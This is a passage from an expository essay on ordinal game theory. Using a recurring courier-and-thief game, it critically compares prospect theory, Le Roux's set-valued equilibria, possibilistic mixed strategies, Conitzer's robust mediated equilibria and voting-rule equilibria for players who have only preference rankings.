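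The 1979 version of prospect theory distorts the chance of each outcome separately, which can make a lottery seem better than one that dominates it. Cumulative prospect theory, from 1992, avoids this by distorting the chance of doing at least as well or at least as badly as each outcome. Metzger and Rieger nevertheless find that the 1979 version is the better choice for games. Under that version, a player never chooses a strategy if another pure strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The outcomes of both strategies depend on the same choices by the opponent, so they have the same distorted weights, and the strategy with the higher payoffs always has the higher value.

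Under the cumulative version, they give an example in which a player called Sally prefers a certain 5 to a strategy that pays 6 or 7, depending on which of two equally likely choices her opponent makes. Her reference point is 7, so she counts 6 as a loss and 7 as a gain, and gives each a weight of about 0.35. These weights add up to only 0.71, so the strategy scores 4.6, even though it always pays more than 5. The certain 5 is a loss whatever her opponent does, so its weights add up to 1 and it scores 5.

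This example depends on measuring Sally's payoffs from zero. The usual form of the theory measures them from a reference point, and an outcome at that point has a value of zero. The certain 5 is then a loss of 2, while the other strategy carries only some chance of losing 1, so Sally chooses correctly.

Another of their examples doesn't have this problem. A player can take a certain 1 or choose between two risky strategies. Each pays 3 against a different one of the opponent's two choices and nothing against the other. A coin toss between the risky strategies averages 1.5 whatever the opponent does. But if the opponent also tosses a coin and the player distorts chances strongly enough, each risky strategy scores only 0.6, as does the coin toss between them, so the player takes the certain 1. With the median distortions that Tversky and Kahneman measured, the coin toss scores about 1.26 and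 the player prefers it. An analyst who uses cumulative prospect theory therefore can't safely discard a strategy just because a mix dominates it, at least until she has measured how strongly the player distorts chances.

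## Replacing probabilities with sets or degrees of possibility

A player who randomises produces a lottery, and lotteries are hard to compare. We can avoid comparing them by describing a player's possible actions without probabilities. Le Roux, who found no natural way to extend a ranking to lotteries, lists only the actions that a player may take. A later approach grades these actions by how possible they are, on an ordinal scale.

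### Sets of actions

A strategy in Le Roux's approach is a non-empty set of actions. If the courier's set contains both routes, she may take either, and the theory attaches no chance to either one. Given the others' sets, an action is a best reply if it passes three tests:

- no other action is at least as good against everything the others could do in the whole game, and better against something;
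- no other action is at least as good against everything in the others' sets, and better against something;
- against at least one thing in the others' sets, no other action is better.

An equilibrium is a profile of sets in which every action in a player's set is a best reply to the others' sets.

The tests only compare one outcome with another, so players don't need preferences over lotteries. They don't even need to rank every pair of outcomes. Le Roux requires only a strict partial order, which means that strict preferences are transitive and nobody prefers an outcome to itself.

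To find an equilibrium, we start with each player's full set of actions and delete those that aren't best replies. We then repeat this with the smaller sets until we can't delete any more. The result is an equilibrium as long as every player has at least one action left.

No player ever runs out of actions, because some action passes the tests in every round. To find it, we pick one thing the others may still do in the latest round and an action that no other beats against it. Among the actions that give the same outcome as this one in that case, we choose one that no other dominates across everything the others may do in that round. Among the actions that match this new choice across that whole set, we choose one that no other dominates across the larger set from the round before, and so on back to the full game. Each choice preserves the properties of the earlier ones, so the final action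 is a best reply in every round. The procedure is also fast, since by Le Roux's rough estimate the work grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles.

Le Roux applies the elimination procedure to a game with five rows and five columns. The row player first deletes row 5, because row 3 is never worse and sometimes better. The row player also deletes row 4, which gives a payoff of 1 against every column but is not the best reply to any single column. The column player deletes column 5, which column 1 dominates, and then column 4, which is no longer the best reply to any remaining row. That leaves this table, with the row player's payoff first.

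| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Row 3 is not the best reply to any column, so the procedure removes it next. It then removes column 3, because column 2 is as good against row 1 and better against row 2. It stops with two rows and two columns left.

Two of the four remaining cells are pure equilibria of the whole game, and one, row 2 with column 1, gives each player a payoff of 3. The set-valued answer does not distinguish these equilibria from the other two cells, which give the row player nothing. An analyst should therefore look for pure equilibria before using the procedure.

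Le Roux also considers all two-player games with two actions per player and payoffs of 1 or −1. A player's average payoff is 0 across all cells of these games, but Le Roux reports an average of 3/8 across the cells inside the equilibrium that the procedure finds.

The correct figure is slightly higher, 29/64 or about 0.45. Le Roux's sum includes 0 for the two payoff tables in which each of a player's actions is best against a different action of the opponent. But in 10 of the opponent's 16 possible tables, one of the opponent's actions dominates the other, so the opponent deletes the dominated action and the player can then be sure of getting 1.

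Most of the gain comes from avoiding dominated actions. A player who did only that, against an opponent who tossed a coin, would already average 3/8. The comparison also reintroduces probabilities by giving every cell in the equilibrium equal weight. This is harmless here because there are only two payoff levels.

### What the courier and the thief learn

In the courier game, each of the courier's routes is best against one of the thief's hiding places, so neither route dominates the other. The same holds for the thief's hiding places, so the procedure deletes nothing. The only equilibrium is also the one in which each player's set contains both actions, because if one player's set contained a single action, the other would have a single best reply to it, and the first player would then want to switch.

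So the courier may take either route, the thief may wait in either place, and any of the four outcomes may occur. They can conclude from this that no definite choice is stable, but not that the thief should favour the bridge. That does follow from the courier's ranking once we compare lotteries by stochastic dominance.

The procedure is more useful when a player has an option to discard. If the courier could also use the ford beside the bridge, she would delete the ford because the bridge dominates it. But the third test can discard a sensible option. Suppose she can leave the parcel at a depot, which she ranks between a late delivery and a robbery. If the thief is on the bridge, the tunnel is better than the depot, and if he is in the tunnel, the bridge is better. The depot is never best, so she deletes it.

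Yet the depot may be her best choice when she doesn't know where he is. With our usual utilities of 0.8 for a late delivery and 0.3 for a robbery, both routes average 0.53 when the thief is on the bridge two days in three. If the depot is worth 0.7 to her, she should use it. Le Roux notes that less strict tests also guarantee an equilibrium, and she would keep the depot if we dropped the third test.

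She would also keep it under a much older proposal, the saddle, which Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953. *An Ordinal Minimax Theorem* (Brandt, Brill and Suksompong, 2014) studies its weak form. A weak saddle is a pair of sets of actions, one for each player. For every action outside a player's set, some action inside it does at least as well against everything in the opponent's set, and no smaller pair of sets within the saddle has this property. With the depot added, the only weak saddle of the courier game contains all three of her options and both of his.

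Brandt and colleagues prove that all the weak saddles of a zero-sum game have the same table of payoffs, apart from the order of the rows and columns. Each also contains all the actions used in some Nash equilibrium of the game. Weak saddles depend only on the order of the payoffs, so this holds for any utilities that fit the ranking and keep the game zero-sum. Le Roux's three tests don't guarantee this. If the thief's utilities are exactly opposed to the courier's and the depot is worth 0.7 to her, she uses the depot in every Nash equilibrium, but Le Roux's set excludes it.

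### Degrees of possibility

In the courier game, the mixed equilibrium changed when we altered the players' numbers but kept their rankings the same. Ben Amor, Fargier and Sabbadin (2017), in *Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, find the same problem in a game between two firms that each choose packaging X or Y. The newcomer wants its packaging to differ from the established firm's, while the established firm wants the two to look alike.

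They therefore replace probabilities with a possibility distribution, which gives each action a level on a finite scale from impossible to fully possible. At least one action must be fully possible. The levels express how willing the player is to take each action and, for everyone else, how likely the action is. A pair of actions gets the lower of the two actions' levels.

The same scale also measures how good the outcomes are. With four levels from 0 to 3, outcomes H, R, L and E are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the courier, and at 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the thief.

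A player's "pessimistic utility" takes the place of the average. For each pair of actions, we reverse the possibility, so that 3 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 1. We then take either this number or the level of the outcome, whichever is higher. The pessimistic utility is the lowest result:

min over all pairs of max(reversed possibility, level of the outcome).

A fully possible outcome counts at its own level, while an impossible one counts as 3 and so never lowers the result. If every outcome is fully possible, the rule is maximin.

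Suppose both of the courier's routes are fully possible, and the thief's levels are 3 for the bridge and 2 for the tunnel. The courier's calculation is as follows.

| Courier | Thief | Possibility | Reversed | Outcome and level | Higher number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Bridge | 3 | 0 | R, 1 | 1 |
| Bridge | Tunnel | 2 | 1 | E, 3 | 3 |
| Tunnel | Bridge | 3 | 0 | L, 2 | 2 |
| Tunnel | Tunnel | 2 | 1 | H, 0 | 1 |

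The lowest number is 1 for each route, so she can't do better by committing to either one. The thief's pessimistic utility is also 1. Waiting on the bridge for certain would give him the same, and waiting in the tunnel for certain would give him 0. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so their strategies form a possibilistic mixed equilibrium as Ben Amor and colleagues define it.

The game has two other equilibria on this scale. The thief's levels are the same in both, but the courier lowers the bridge to 2 in one and the tunnel to 2 in the other. This resembles the result from stochastic dominance, where the thief must favour the bridge and the courier may favour either route.

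### One scale for likelihood and preference

The resemblance depends on where we place the outcomes on the scale. In the table, a beating with possibility 2 counts the same as a fully possible robbery, since both come to 1. The courier's ranking doesn't imply this, so she also has to judge how unlikely a beating must be before it is no worse than a robbery. She would make much the same judgment in a standard gamble, but give her answer as a percentage instead of a level.

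Ben Amor and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood and preference must be comparable, and add that expected utility theory makes a similar assumption. But they gave up utilities because the equilibrium changed with numbers that the ranking didn't determine, and possibilistic equilibria have the same problem.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4. The courier puts H, R, L and E at 0, 1, 3 and 4, while the thief puts E, L, R and H at 0, 2, 3 and 4. Neither player's ranking has changed, but in every equilibrium the courier's tunnel is now at 4 and her bridge at 2, so she can no longer favour the bridge. This happens because the thief's level for late delivery is now above the courier's level for robbery, so the method also relies on comparing one player's levels with the other's.

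### Finding a possibilistic equilibrium

Ben Amor and colleagues state that every ordinal game has a possibilistic mixed equilibrium, and give a procedure meant to find one in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that ordinary mixed equilibria are hard to compute in general. The procedure starts with every action fully possible. The players take turns, and each player finds the actions that hold down their pessimistic utility and lowers those actions' possibility just enough to raise that utility. The procedure must end quickly because every change lowers some action's possibility by at least one level.

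However, the procedure can stop too early. When Ben Amor and colleagues apply it to the packaging game, they stop while the newcomer could still raise its pessimistic utility from 1 to 2 by choosing X for certain. A few more steps correct this, leaving both firms with X fully possible and Y two levels lower.

More steps don't help in the courier game with five levels if the courier goes first. She lowers her level for the tunnel while the thief might be anywhere. He later lowers his level for the tunnel, which makes it her better route. By then the bridge is her only fully possible route, so she can't lower its level, and the procedure never raises levels. The procedure therefore stops, although she would gain by taking the tunnel for certain. If the thief goes first, the procedure reaches an equilibrium. An analyst can catch such errors by comparing the final result with each definite action.

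*Games in possibility capacities with payoff expressed by fuzzy integral* (2019) proves that equilibria also exist when players minimise a possibilistic counterpart of expected loss on a continuous scale, which amounts to maximising pessimistic utility.

### What guaranteed existence is worth

Ben Amor and colleagues present their definition of a mixed equilibrium for ordinal games as the first. But Hosni and Marchioni point out in *Possibilistic Randomisation in Strategic-form Games* that their own earlier papers had already introduced possibilistic mixed strategies. They compare ordinary mixed strategies to the imaginary number i, which mathematicians introduced so that every problem of a certain kind would have a solution.

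Such a guarantee can mean little in the ordinal version that Hosni and Marchioni study. This version uses an optimistic utility, which takes the lower of the possibility and the outcome's level for each pair of actions, then the highest of these values. If everyone treats every action as fully possible, each player counts on getting their favourite outcome, and nobody can improve on that. The courier expects an early delivery and the thief expects to beat her up, which is an equilibrium but gives neither of them any guidance. Ben Amor and colleagues reject the optimistic rule as unnatural in competitive games.

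The pessimistic rule gives advice, but a ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether the advice suits the player. Suppose the courier has the depot again and puts H, R, the depot, L and E at levels 0 to 4. If the thief might be in either place, the rule gives the depot level 2, the bridge 1 and the tunnel 0. Using the depot for certain is therefore an equilibrium strategy, whereas under Le Roux's three tests she would never use it. When the thief is on the bridge two days in three, either route averages 0.53, so the rule is right for a courier who values the depot at 0.7 but wrong for one who values it at 0.35, even though both have the same ranking. The weak saddle keeps all three options, which is safer but leaves the decision to the courier.

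It is also unclear what the thief should do with a level of 2 for the tunnel. Ben Amor and colleagues interpret the levels as commitments that players trade in a negotiation before a game they play once. That might suit two firms discussing packaging, but the thief has no reason to tell the courier where he is more willing to wait. An insurer also can't calculate the number of lost parcels from the levels.

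The loss is clearest in matching pennies. With only two levels of possibility, a possibility distribution is a set of actions, and in the only equilibrium both actions are possible for each player. Each player's pessimistic utility is then 0, the same as for a certain loss. But a player who tosses a coin wins half the time, whatever the other does. Because the game has only two outcomes, ranking them is enough to compare lotteries, so there is no reason to give up probabilities here.

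More recent work on possibilistic strategies has partly returned to numerical utilities. Corsi, Hosni and Marchioni (2024), in *Some notes on possibilistic randomisation with t-norm based joint distributions*, multiply possibilities by the gaps between utilities, so a ranking of outcomes is no longer enough. They find that the set of equilibria also depends on the rule for combining the players' possibilities. Taking the lower of the two, as Ben Amor and colleagues do, gives the largest set.

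Dropping probabilities makes most sense when nobody knows them and no player controls them. In *A model for multiple outcomes games*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis describe a robot electrician and a robot painter who share one ladder. The result depends on the order in which their actions occur as well as on the plans they choose, so each pair of plans leads to a set of possible outcomes with unknown probabilities. The robots compare these sets, taking into account whether they could agree on one of the outcomes, and then look for a pure equilibrium. Ben Larbi and colleagues rule out mixed strategies because the rankings don't show how strongly the players prefer one outcome to another.

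## Keeping probabilities without utilities: punishment and voting rules

A player who gives up probabilities cannot calculate that tossing a coin wins matching pennies half the time. Two recent proposals keep ordinary probabilities and change what counts as an equilibrium. Conitzer lets the players agree on a lottery and punish anyone who deviates from it. Gemp and colleagues keep the form of Nash's definition but use a voting rule to decide which strategies are best replies.

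### Agreements backed by punishment

Suppose the courier and the thief meet every working day for years, and each cares only about the long-run average. They could agree to rotate through certain pairs of actions in fixed proportions. If one breaks the agreement, the other switches to a punishing strategy from then on. Results known as folk theorems show that such threats can sustain many agreements that would not be equilibria of a single encounter.

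A single encounter is enough if the players have a mediator. Each player decides whether to let the mediator choose his or her action. If both do, the mediator draws a pair of actions from the agreed lottery. If only one does, the mediator uses that player's action to punish the other.

A robust mediated equilibrium consists of an agreed lottery over the players' joint actions and, for each player, a lottery that the others use to punish that player. It must satisfy the following condition for every player, every utility function u consistent with that player's ranking, and every action a the player might take instead:

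average of u under the agreement ≥ average of u from playing a against the punishment.

Because the inequality must hold for every consistent utility function, the agreement has to stochastically dominate or match every deviation.

This is much more demanding than a dominance equilibrium, because a single incomparable alternative is enough to break the agreement. Robust mediated equilibria may not exist, although every pure equilibrium is one, since the players can keep playing it whatever happens.

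### Why the courier and the thief can't agree

The courier game has no robust mediated equilibrium. Conitzer proves this by considering players with extreme utilities.

The agreement can't include an early delivery. The thief might mind only early deliveries, with utility 0 for E and 1 for everything else. He can prevent E by always waiting on the bridge, however the courier punishes him, so he would break any agreement that gave E a positive chance. Likewise, a courier who minds only beatings can avoid them by always taking the bridge, so the agreement can't include H either.

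But E is the courier's favourite outcome. Suppose her utility is 1 for E and 0 for everything else. The agreement gives her 0, so the punishment must also hold her to 0. This means the thief must punish her by always waiting on the bridge, because if he were ever in the tunnel, she could take the bridge and sometimes deliver early. H is the thief's favourite, so by the same argument she must punish him by always taking the bridge.

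These punishments are too mild for players with other utilities. If the thief always waits on the bridge, the courier can take the tunnel and always deliver late. A courier with a utility of 1 for either kind of delivery would then get 1, so the agreement must also give her 1, which rules out R. If the courier always takes the bridge, the thief can wait there and always rob her. A thief with a utility of 1 for both R and H would then get 1, which rules out L and leaves no outcome for them to agree on.

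In a repeated game, a punisher might do better by learning from the other player's behaviour. In Conitzer's example, a player has one of three favourite colours, and the punisher doesn't know which. In each round both name a colour, and the player scores 1 if she names her favourite and the punisher names a different one. If the punisher uses a fixed mix, a player whose favourite is the colour he names least often can score at least two-thirds of the time. If he always names the colour she chose in the previous round, he holds her to one half, whatever her favourite is.

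Learning would not help the courier and the thief, however. A courier who cares only about delivery can toss a coin every day and deliver half the time, whatever the thief learns. A thief who cares only about catching her can also toss a coin and catch her half the time, whatever she learns. Since E and H are still impossible, the agreement would have to be an even split between L and R. Suppose a courier has a utility of 1 for E, 0.1 for L and 0 for the rest. The agreement is worth 0.05 to her, but if she takes the bridge one day in eleven, she averages about 0.09 wherever the thief waits.

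### Games that do have robust agreements

If the courier and the thief care only about whether the parcel arrives, they are playing matching pennies, and they can agree on an even chance of arrival. Each punishes a breach by tossing a coin to choose an action. Every action gives an even chance against a coin toss, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. No other probability would work, because each player can secure an even chance alone.

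Conitzer also embeds the courier game in a larger game that has a robust equilibrium. Each player gets two extra, peaceful actions. If both players choose peaceful actions, their choices determine which of two truces they reach. If only one does, that player gets their worst outcome and the other gets their favourite. The courier prefers the first truce to E and ranks the second between L and R. The thief prefers the second truce to H and ranks the first between R and L.

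They can agree to toss a coin to choose between the truces. If one of them breaks the agreement, the other tosses a coin to choose between the two original actions. A courier who breaks it and takes the bridge then has an even chance of E or R. She is better off with the agreement, because she prefers her favourite truce to E and her other truce to R. If she takes the tunnel, she has an even chance of L or H, which is even worse. The same is true for the thief. So the courier game can provide the threat that enforces an agreement, even though it has no robust agreement of its own.

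### Computing an agreement

The unknowns are the probabilities in the agreement and in the punishments, and every condition is a linear inequality in them. A computer can therefore find a robust equilibrium, or show that none exists, by linear programming, a standard and fast method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. That sum could be the chance that the parcel arrives, for example.

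When the rankings are complete, we need one inequality for each combination of a player, an action the player might switch to, and an outcome used as a threshold. The courier game has eight unknown probabilities and twelve such inequalities, not counting those with the worst outcome as the threshold.

If players can't rank some pairs of outcomes, the thresholds are upward-closed sets, and there may be too many to list. Conitzer instead generates inequalities only as needed. Given a candidate agreement, the network-flow test for dominance either confirms that it satisfies every inequality or finds one that it violates. Total computing time still grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

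The method also works when an analyst knows some of a player's preferences between lotteries. Suppose a player likes A at least as much as B, and at least as much as a 60 per cent chance of B and a 40 per cent chance of C. The player might still prefer an even chance of B or C to A. If the utilities are 0.45 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, both conditions hold, but the even chance is worth 0.5. Checking only utilities of 0 and 1 would miss this, so the computer has to solve a second linear program to look for violations.

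Even rough measurements of utility can make an agreement possible in the courier game. Suppose we use standard gambles to measure the courier's utilities as 0.8 for L and 0.3 for R, and the thief's as 0.5 for R and 0.2 for L, each accurate to within 0.04. The earlier bargain, a 57 per cent chance of E and a 43 per cent chance of H, gives her 0.57 and him 0.43. If he punishes her by waiting on the bridge two days in three, she gets at most 0.56. If she punishes him by taking the bridge eight days in thirteen, he gets at most about 0.42. The agreement is therefore robust to errors of that size, whereas no agreement is robust when we know only the rankings.

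Computation becomes hard when the information about preferences includes either-or statements, such as "she prefers A to B, or she prefers A to C". Conitzer shows how to turn any logical formula into a set of such statements about one player in a game, so that the game has a robust equilibrium exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is therefore coNP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

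### Treating the opponent's actions as votes

Gemp and colleagues start with less information than a ranking of outcomes. In what they call a context-ordinal game, each player ranks only their own actions, separately for each combination of actions the others might take. The courier says she prefers the tunnel if the thief is on the bridge and the bridge if he is in the tunnel, but not how an early delivery compares with a late one.

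We find her best reply to a mixed strategy by treating each of these rankings as a ballot, weighted by the probability that the opponent plays the action the ranking applies to. A voting rule takes the weighted ballots and returns a set of mixed strategies, which must include every mix of its members. A profile is a context-ordinal Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy belongs to the set that the rule returns for that player.

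Gemp and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays rock 25 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 45 per cent.

| Opponent plays | Weight | Ballot, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | Paper, rock, scissors |
| Paper | 30% | Scissors, paper, rock |
| Scissors | 45% | Rock, scissors, paper |

The Borda count gives an action 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. Rock averages 1.15 points, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.8, so rock is the best reply.

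Another rule, which selects a maximal lottery, gives a different answer. A maximal lottery is a mix that no single action beats on average in head-to-head votes. Here paper beats rock with 55 per cent of the vote, rock beats scissors with 70 per cent, and scissors beats paper with 75 per cent, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery is 50 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 10 per cent scissors.

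The maximal lottery is a bad choice for anyone who prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Rock wins 45 per cent of the time and loses 30 per cent, while the maximal lottery wins and loses 35.5 per cent each, so rock stochastically dominates it. Gemp and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries never select a dominated strategy, but their definition of dominance compares results only when the opponent's action is the same, so it doesn't treat a win against scissors as equal to a win against paper.

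### When an equilibrium exists

The existence theorem is an application of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941. An equilibrium exists if every player's best replies are upper hemicontinuous, which means that a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit of the opponents' strategies. (This is the condition that failed for the courier who put avoiding beatings first.)

For a voting rule, the condition mainly concerns ties. If two actions tie, the rule must allow either action and every mix of the two. A rule that broke all the courier's ties in favour of the bridge would leave the courier game without an equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues list several types of rule that meet the condition, including the Borda count, other rules that give points for each rank, and maximal lotteries.

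### The courier game under a voting rule

With only two actions, majority voting, the Borda count and maximal lotteries all give the same best replies. Let p be the chance that the courier takes the bridge, and q the chance that the thief is there. The courier's ballot for the tunnel has weight q and her ballot for the bridge has weight 1 − q, so the tunnel wins if q is above 1/2, the bridge wins if q is below 1/2, and they tie at 1/2. The thief's best reply is the bridge if p is above 1/2 and the tunnel if p is below 1/2. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

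This profile is also the equilibrium of matching pennies, which has the same ballots. But as we saw earlier, the bridge dominates the tunnel for the courier when q is 1/2, so no utilities consistent with her ranking make the profile a Nash equilibrium. With utilities of 0.8 for L and 0.3 for R, the bridge is worth 0.65 to her, while a coin toss between the routes is worth only 0.525.

Gemp and colleagues call their definition "naturally robust to mis-specification of utilities", meaning that the equilibrium stays the same when the utilities change but the rankings of actions don't. Conitzer uses "robust" to mean that the players would still want to follow the plan. The voting equilibrium in the courier game is robust only in the first sense, because it is p = q = 1/2 for all consistent utilities, but the courier would want to depart from it under all of them.

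They reply to such objections that an equilibrium doesn't require a full ranking of outcomes. To decide whether to switch, a player only needs to compare her own actions while the others' actions stay fixed. Comparing outcomes in which the others act differently may also be unnatural. For example, suppose one test of an AI model measures perplexity (how well the model predicts text) and another measures accuracy. It is easy to rank the models on each test, but hard to say whether a good score on the first is better than a good score on the second.

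That is a fair reason not to require such comparisons, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ones a player can make. The courier can easily rank an early delivery above a late one, and a robbery above a beating.

The vote also relies on comparisons across the thief's actions. Ballots of equal weight cancel out, as if choosing the right route mattered equally wherever the thief was. For the courier, this means treating the gap between E and H as equal to the gap between L and R, but her ranking implies that the first gap is bigger.

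If she really had no view beyond her two ballots, every pair (p, q) in which both players use both strategies would be a Nash equilibrium for some utilities, as in Le Roux's version of the game. The voting rule selects p = q = 1/2 from these pairs on the assumption that the gaps are equal.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint lottery that no player would rather leave for a fixed action while the others continue as before, so it involves no punishment. Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, considers players who choose from a continuous range and can compare only their own actions, with the others' actions fixed. The joint lotteries that remain equilibria for all utilities consistent with such comparisons are exactly those that put all their probability on pure equilibria. In any other lottery, a player sometimes fails to play a best reply,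 and we can choose utilities that make those occasions outweigh all the others. The same reasoning applies to the courier game, which has no pure equilibrium, so none of its joint lotteries remain equilibria for all such utilities.

### Computing and learning equilibria

An ordinary two-player zero-sum game is easy to solve by linear programming. Gemp and colleagues show that this method can become unavailable under voting rules, even when the players are clearly opposed.

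In their example, one player picks one of three AI agents and the other picks one of two tasks. The agents rank A, C, B on the first task and B, A, C on the second. The second player prefers whichever task the chosen agent ranks lower on. Under the Borda count, switching from C to A on the first task gains the first player a point. The second player loses nothing, because the first task is the worse choice against either agent. The game is therefore not zero-sum, however the points are rescaled.

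Gemp and colleagues conclude that we can't compute context-ordinal equilibria in polynomial time, but the example shows only that one fast method doesn't apply. For maximal lotteries, they find that even when we know which actions the players use, we have to solve a system of quadratic equations. Such systems are hard to solve in general, but the ones from these games may be easier.

Their practical method is to let simulated players learn. Sudden changes in who wins the vote would make learning unstable, so they smooth the best reply by adding noise in three steps:

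1. Change the opponent's probabilities slightly at random.
2. Draw one of the player's own actions at random, and replace each ballot, with some probability, by one that puts this action first.
3. Apply the voting rule, repeat the whole process many times, and average the winners.

If the probability in the second step is 1, the player chooses at random among all the actions. As both kinds of noise shrink to zero, the player's choice approaches an ordinary best reply. In each round of learning, a player makes a smoothed best reply to the opponent's average past play, and ballots are replaced less often as the rounds go on.

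Gemp and colleagues also ask how much a player with hidden utilities could lose by relying on votes. We rescale the player's utilities so that none is negative and, for each opponent action, they add up to 1 across the player's own actions. Some voting rule then guarantees that when the simplest form of this learning ends, neither player can gain more than about 0.75 by switching. This guarantee is weak because no utility on this scale exceeds 1, and it is weaker still if the sums can't all be made equal.

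### Rating game-playing agents

In the first experiment, Gemp and colleagues used published scores of AI agents on Atari video games. One player chooses an agent, and the other chooses a game on which that agent does badly. An agent that does well in equilibrium is therefore good even against an unfavourable choice of games. The usual version of this method rescales the raw scores to a common range from 0 to 1 and treats them as payoffs.

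Gemp and colleagues instead gave each agent one of four grades on each game, according to which quarter of the results its score fell in, and used a voting rule based on grades. They repeated the learning process with ten sets of random numbers, and by their measures the players moved towards an equilibrium. Rainbow, an agent that combines several earlier improvements, came out strongest. Earlier work had ranked it first under nine voting rules that gave every game equal weight, so its position doesn't depend on equal weights.

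However, the grades require comparisons between games. A top-quarter score on one game counts the same as a top-quarter score on another, even if the agents' scores are close together on the first and far apart on the second. This may well be better than comparing raw scores, but context-ordinal games were supposed to make this kind of judgment unnecessary.

### Electing a leader

The second experiment used election data from *To Mask or to Mirror* by Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), who recruited people online, put them in groups of four, and paid them about £10 for roughly 35 minutes. Each group discussed a problem and then elected a leader, whose score on a task determined the group's reward. In some groups, participants appeared only under animal names.

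Each participant said how much they wanted to lead, from 0 to 10, and ranked the other three. The two most willing became the candidates, and the other two members' rankings decided between them, with ties broken at random. With 11 levels of willingness and 6 possible rankings, each participant had 66 possible actions. Participants separately reported whom they would like to see elected, including themselves.

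Gemp and colleagues analysed 115 elections with 460 participants identified by animal names, while Qian and colleagues report 99 complete groups of this type. With maximal lotteries as the voting rule, and assuming that nobody had randomised, Gemp and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the elections were in equilibrium. In the rest, at least one person could have done better by their own stated preferences.

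In one election, a participant called Koala was very willing to lead and won, but had ranked themselves only third among the possible winners. If Koala had shown less interest, Lion and Chicken would have been the candidates, with one vote each, and a coin toss would have elected Koala's first or second choice. This was clearly a mistake, and we can identify it without any voting rule, because an even chance of the best two outcomes dominates getting the third for certain.

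In the same election, the computer program also reported that Chicken could do better. Gemp and colleagues say this is false and attribute the error to the limited number of random samples. If similar errors affected other elections, the true share in equilibrium is higher than 30 per cent.

In another election, where everyone's behaviour was already in equilibrium, the group chose Rabbit, who would have beaten each of the others head to head. Gemp and colleagues then computed an equilibrium of the same election using the Borda count. In that equilibrium, Bear won more than 99 per cent of 10,000 simulated elections. So an election can have equilibria with different winners, and predicting the result requires a further reason to choose among them.

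Here, too, the method doesn't use information the players supplied. Each participant had ranked all four possible winners, so comparing outcomes across the others' actions was possible and natural. An analyst could have checked for stochastic dominance first and used a voting rule only where dominance didn't decide the comparison.

### Have the utilities really gone?

The Borda count still relies on utilities, because it assumes that a player's actions are equally spaced in utility, whatever the opponent does. Gemp and colleagues note in an appendix that any rule that gives points for each rank turns the game into an ordinary game with numerical payoffs. We write each ballot's points into the table and take averages as usual.

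The spacing also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add the ford, which ties with the bridge when the thief is on the bridge and ranks between the bridge and the tunnel when he is in the tunnel. As we saw, the ford is never the courier's best choice. But if tied options share their points, adding it raises the bridge's lead over the tunnel from 1 point to 2 when the thief is in the tunnel, and raises the tunnel's lead over the bridge from 1 point to only 1.5 when he is on the bridge. To keep the courier undecided, he must now wait on the bridge four days in seven instead of one day in two. Under maximal lotteries, adding the ford makes no difference.

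In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) restate an earlier result about choosing a winner when voters' utilities are random and we see only their rankings. To maximize the winner's expected total utility, we should give each rank points equal to its expected utility. If the utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution, this gives the Borda count. If most utilities are low and a few are very high, the gaps between the ranks' points should be unequal. With three options and an exponential distribution, for instance, the gap between first and second place should be twice the gap between second and third. So an analyst who chooses the Borda count on these grounds is making a guess about utilities.

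Maximal lotteries have a stronger claim to avoiding utilities because they don't assign a number to each action. But they count every preference on a ballot equally, whether slight or strong, and the rock-paper-scissors example shows a possible consequence.

Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, explain why no rule of this type can be neutral. Suppose someone compares two options only by which is better in each possible state of the world, as the courier might compare her routes for each place the thief could be. Under mild conditions, she must choose by comparing how likely each option is to be the better one, which can produce cycles. If her preferences must also be complete and transitive, one state has to outweigh all the others together, and the next state counts only if the options tie in the first.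 The Borda count avoids this result by letting other options affect a comparison, and maximal lotteries do so by returning a mix instead of a full ranking.

Conitzer holds that evaluating mixed strategies appears to require cardinal utilities, and therefore turned to punishment. Gemp and colleagues present their definition as a way around this requirement. They show that a mixed equilibrium can exist without anyone measuring utilities, but the voting rule must still determine how much each ballot counts, as the utilities would have done.

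An analyst willing to assume equal spacing could apply it to the courier's four outcomes instead of her two routes. Labelling the outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives q = 3/4, as we found earlier. That figure is no better measured than 1/2, but it is consistent with everything she has said.
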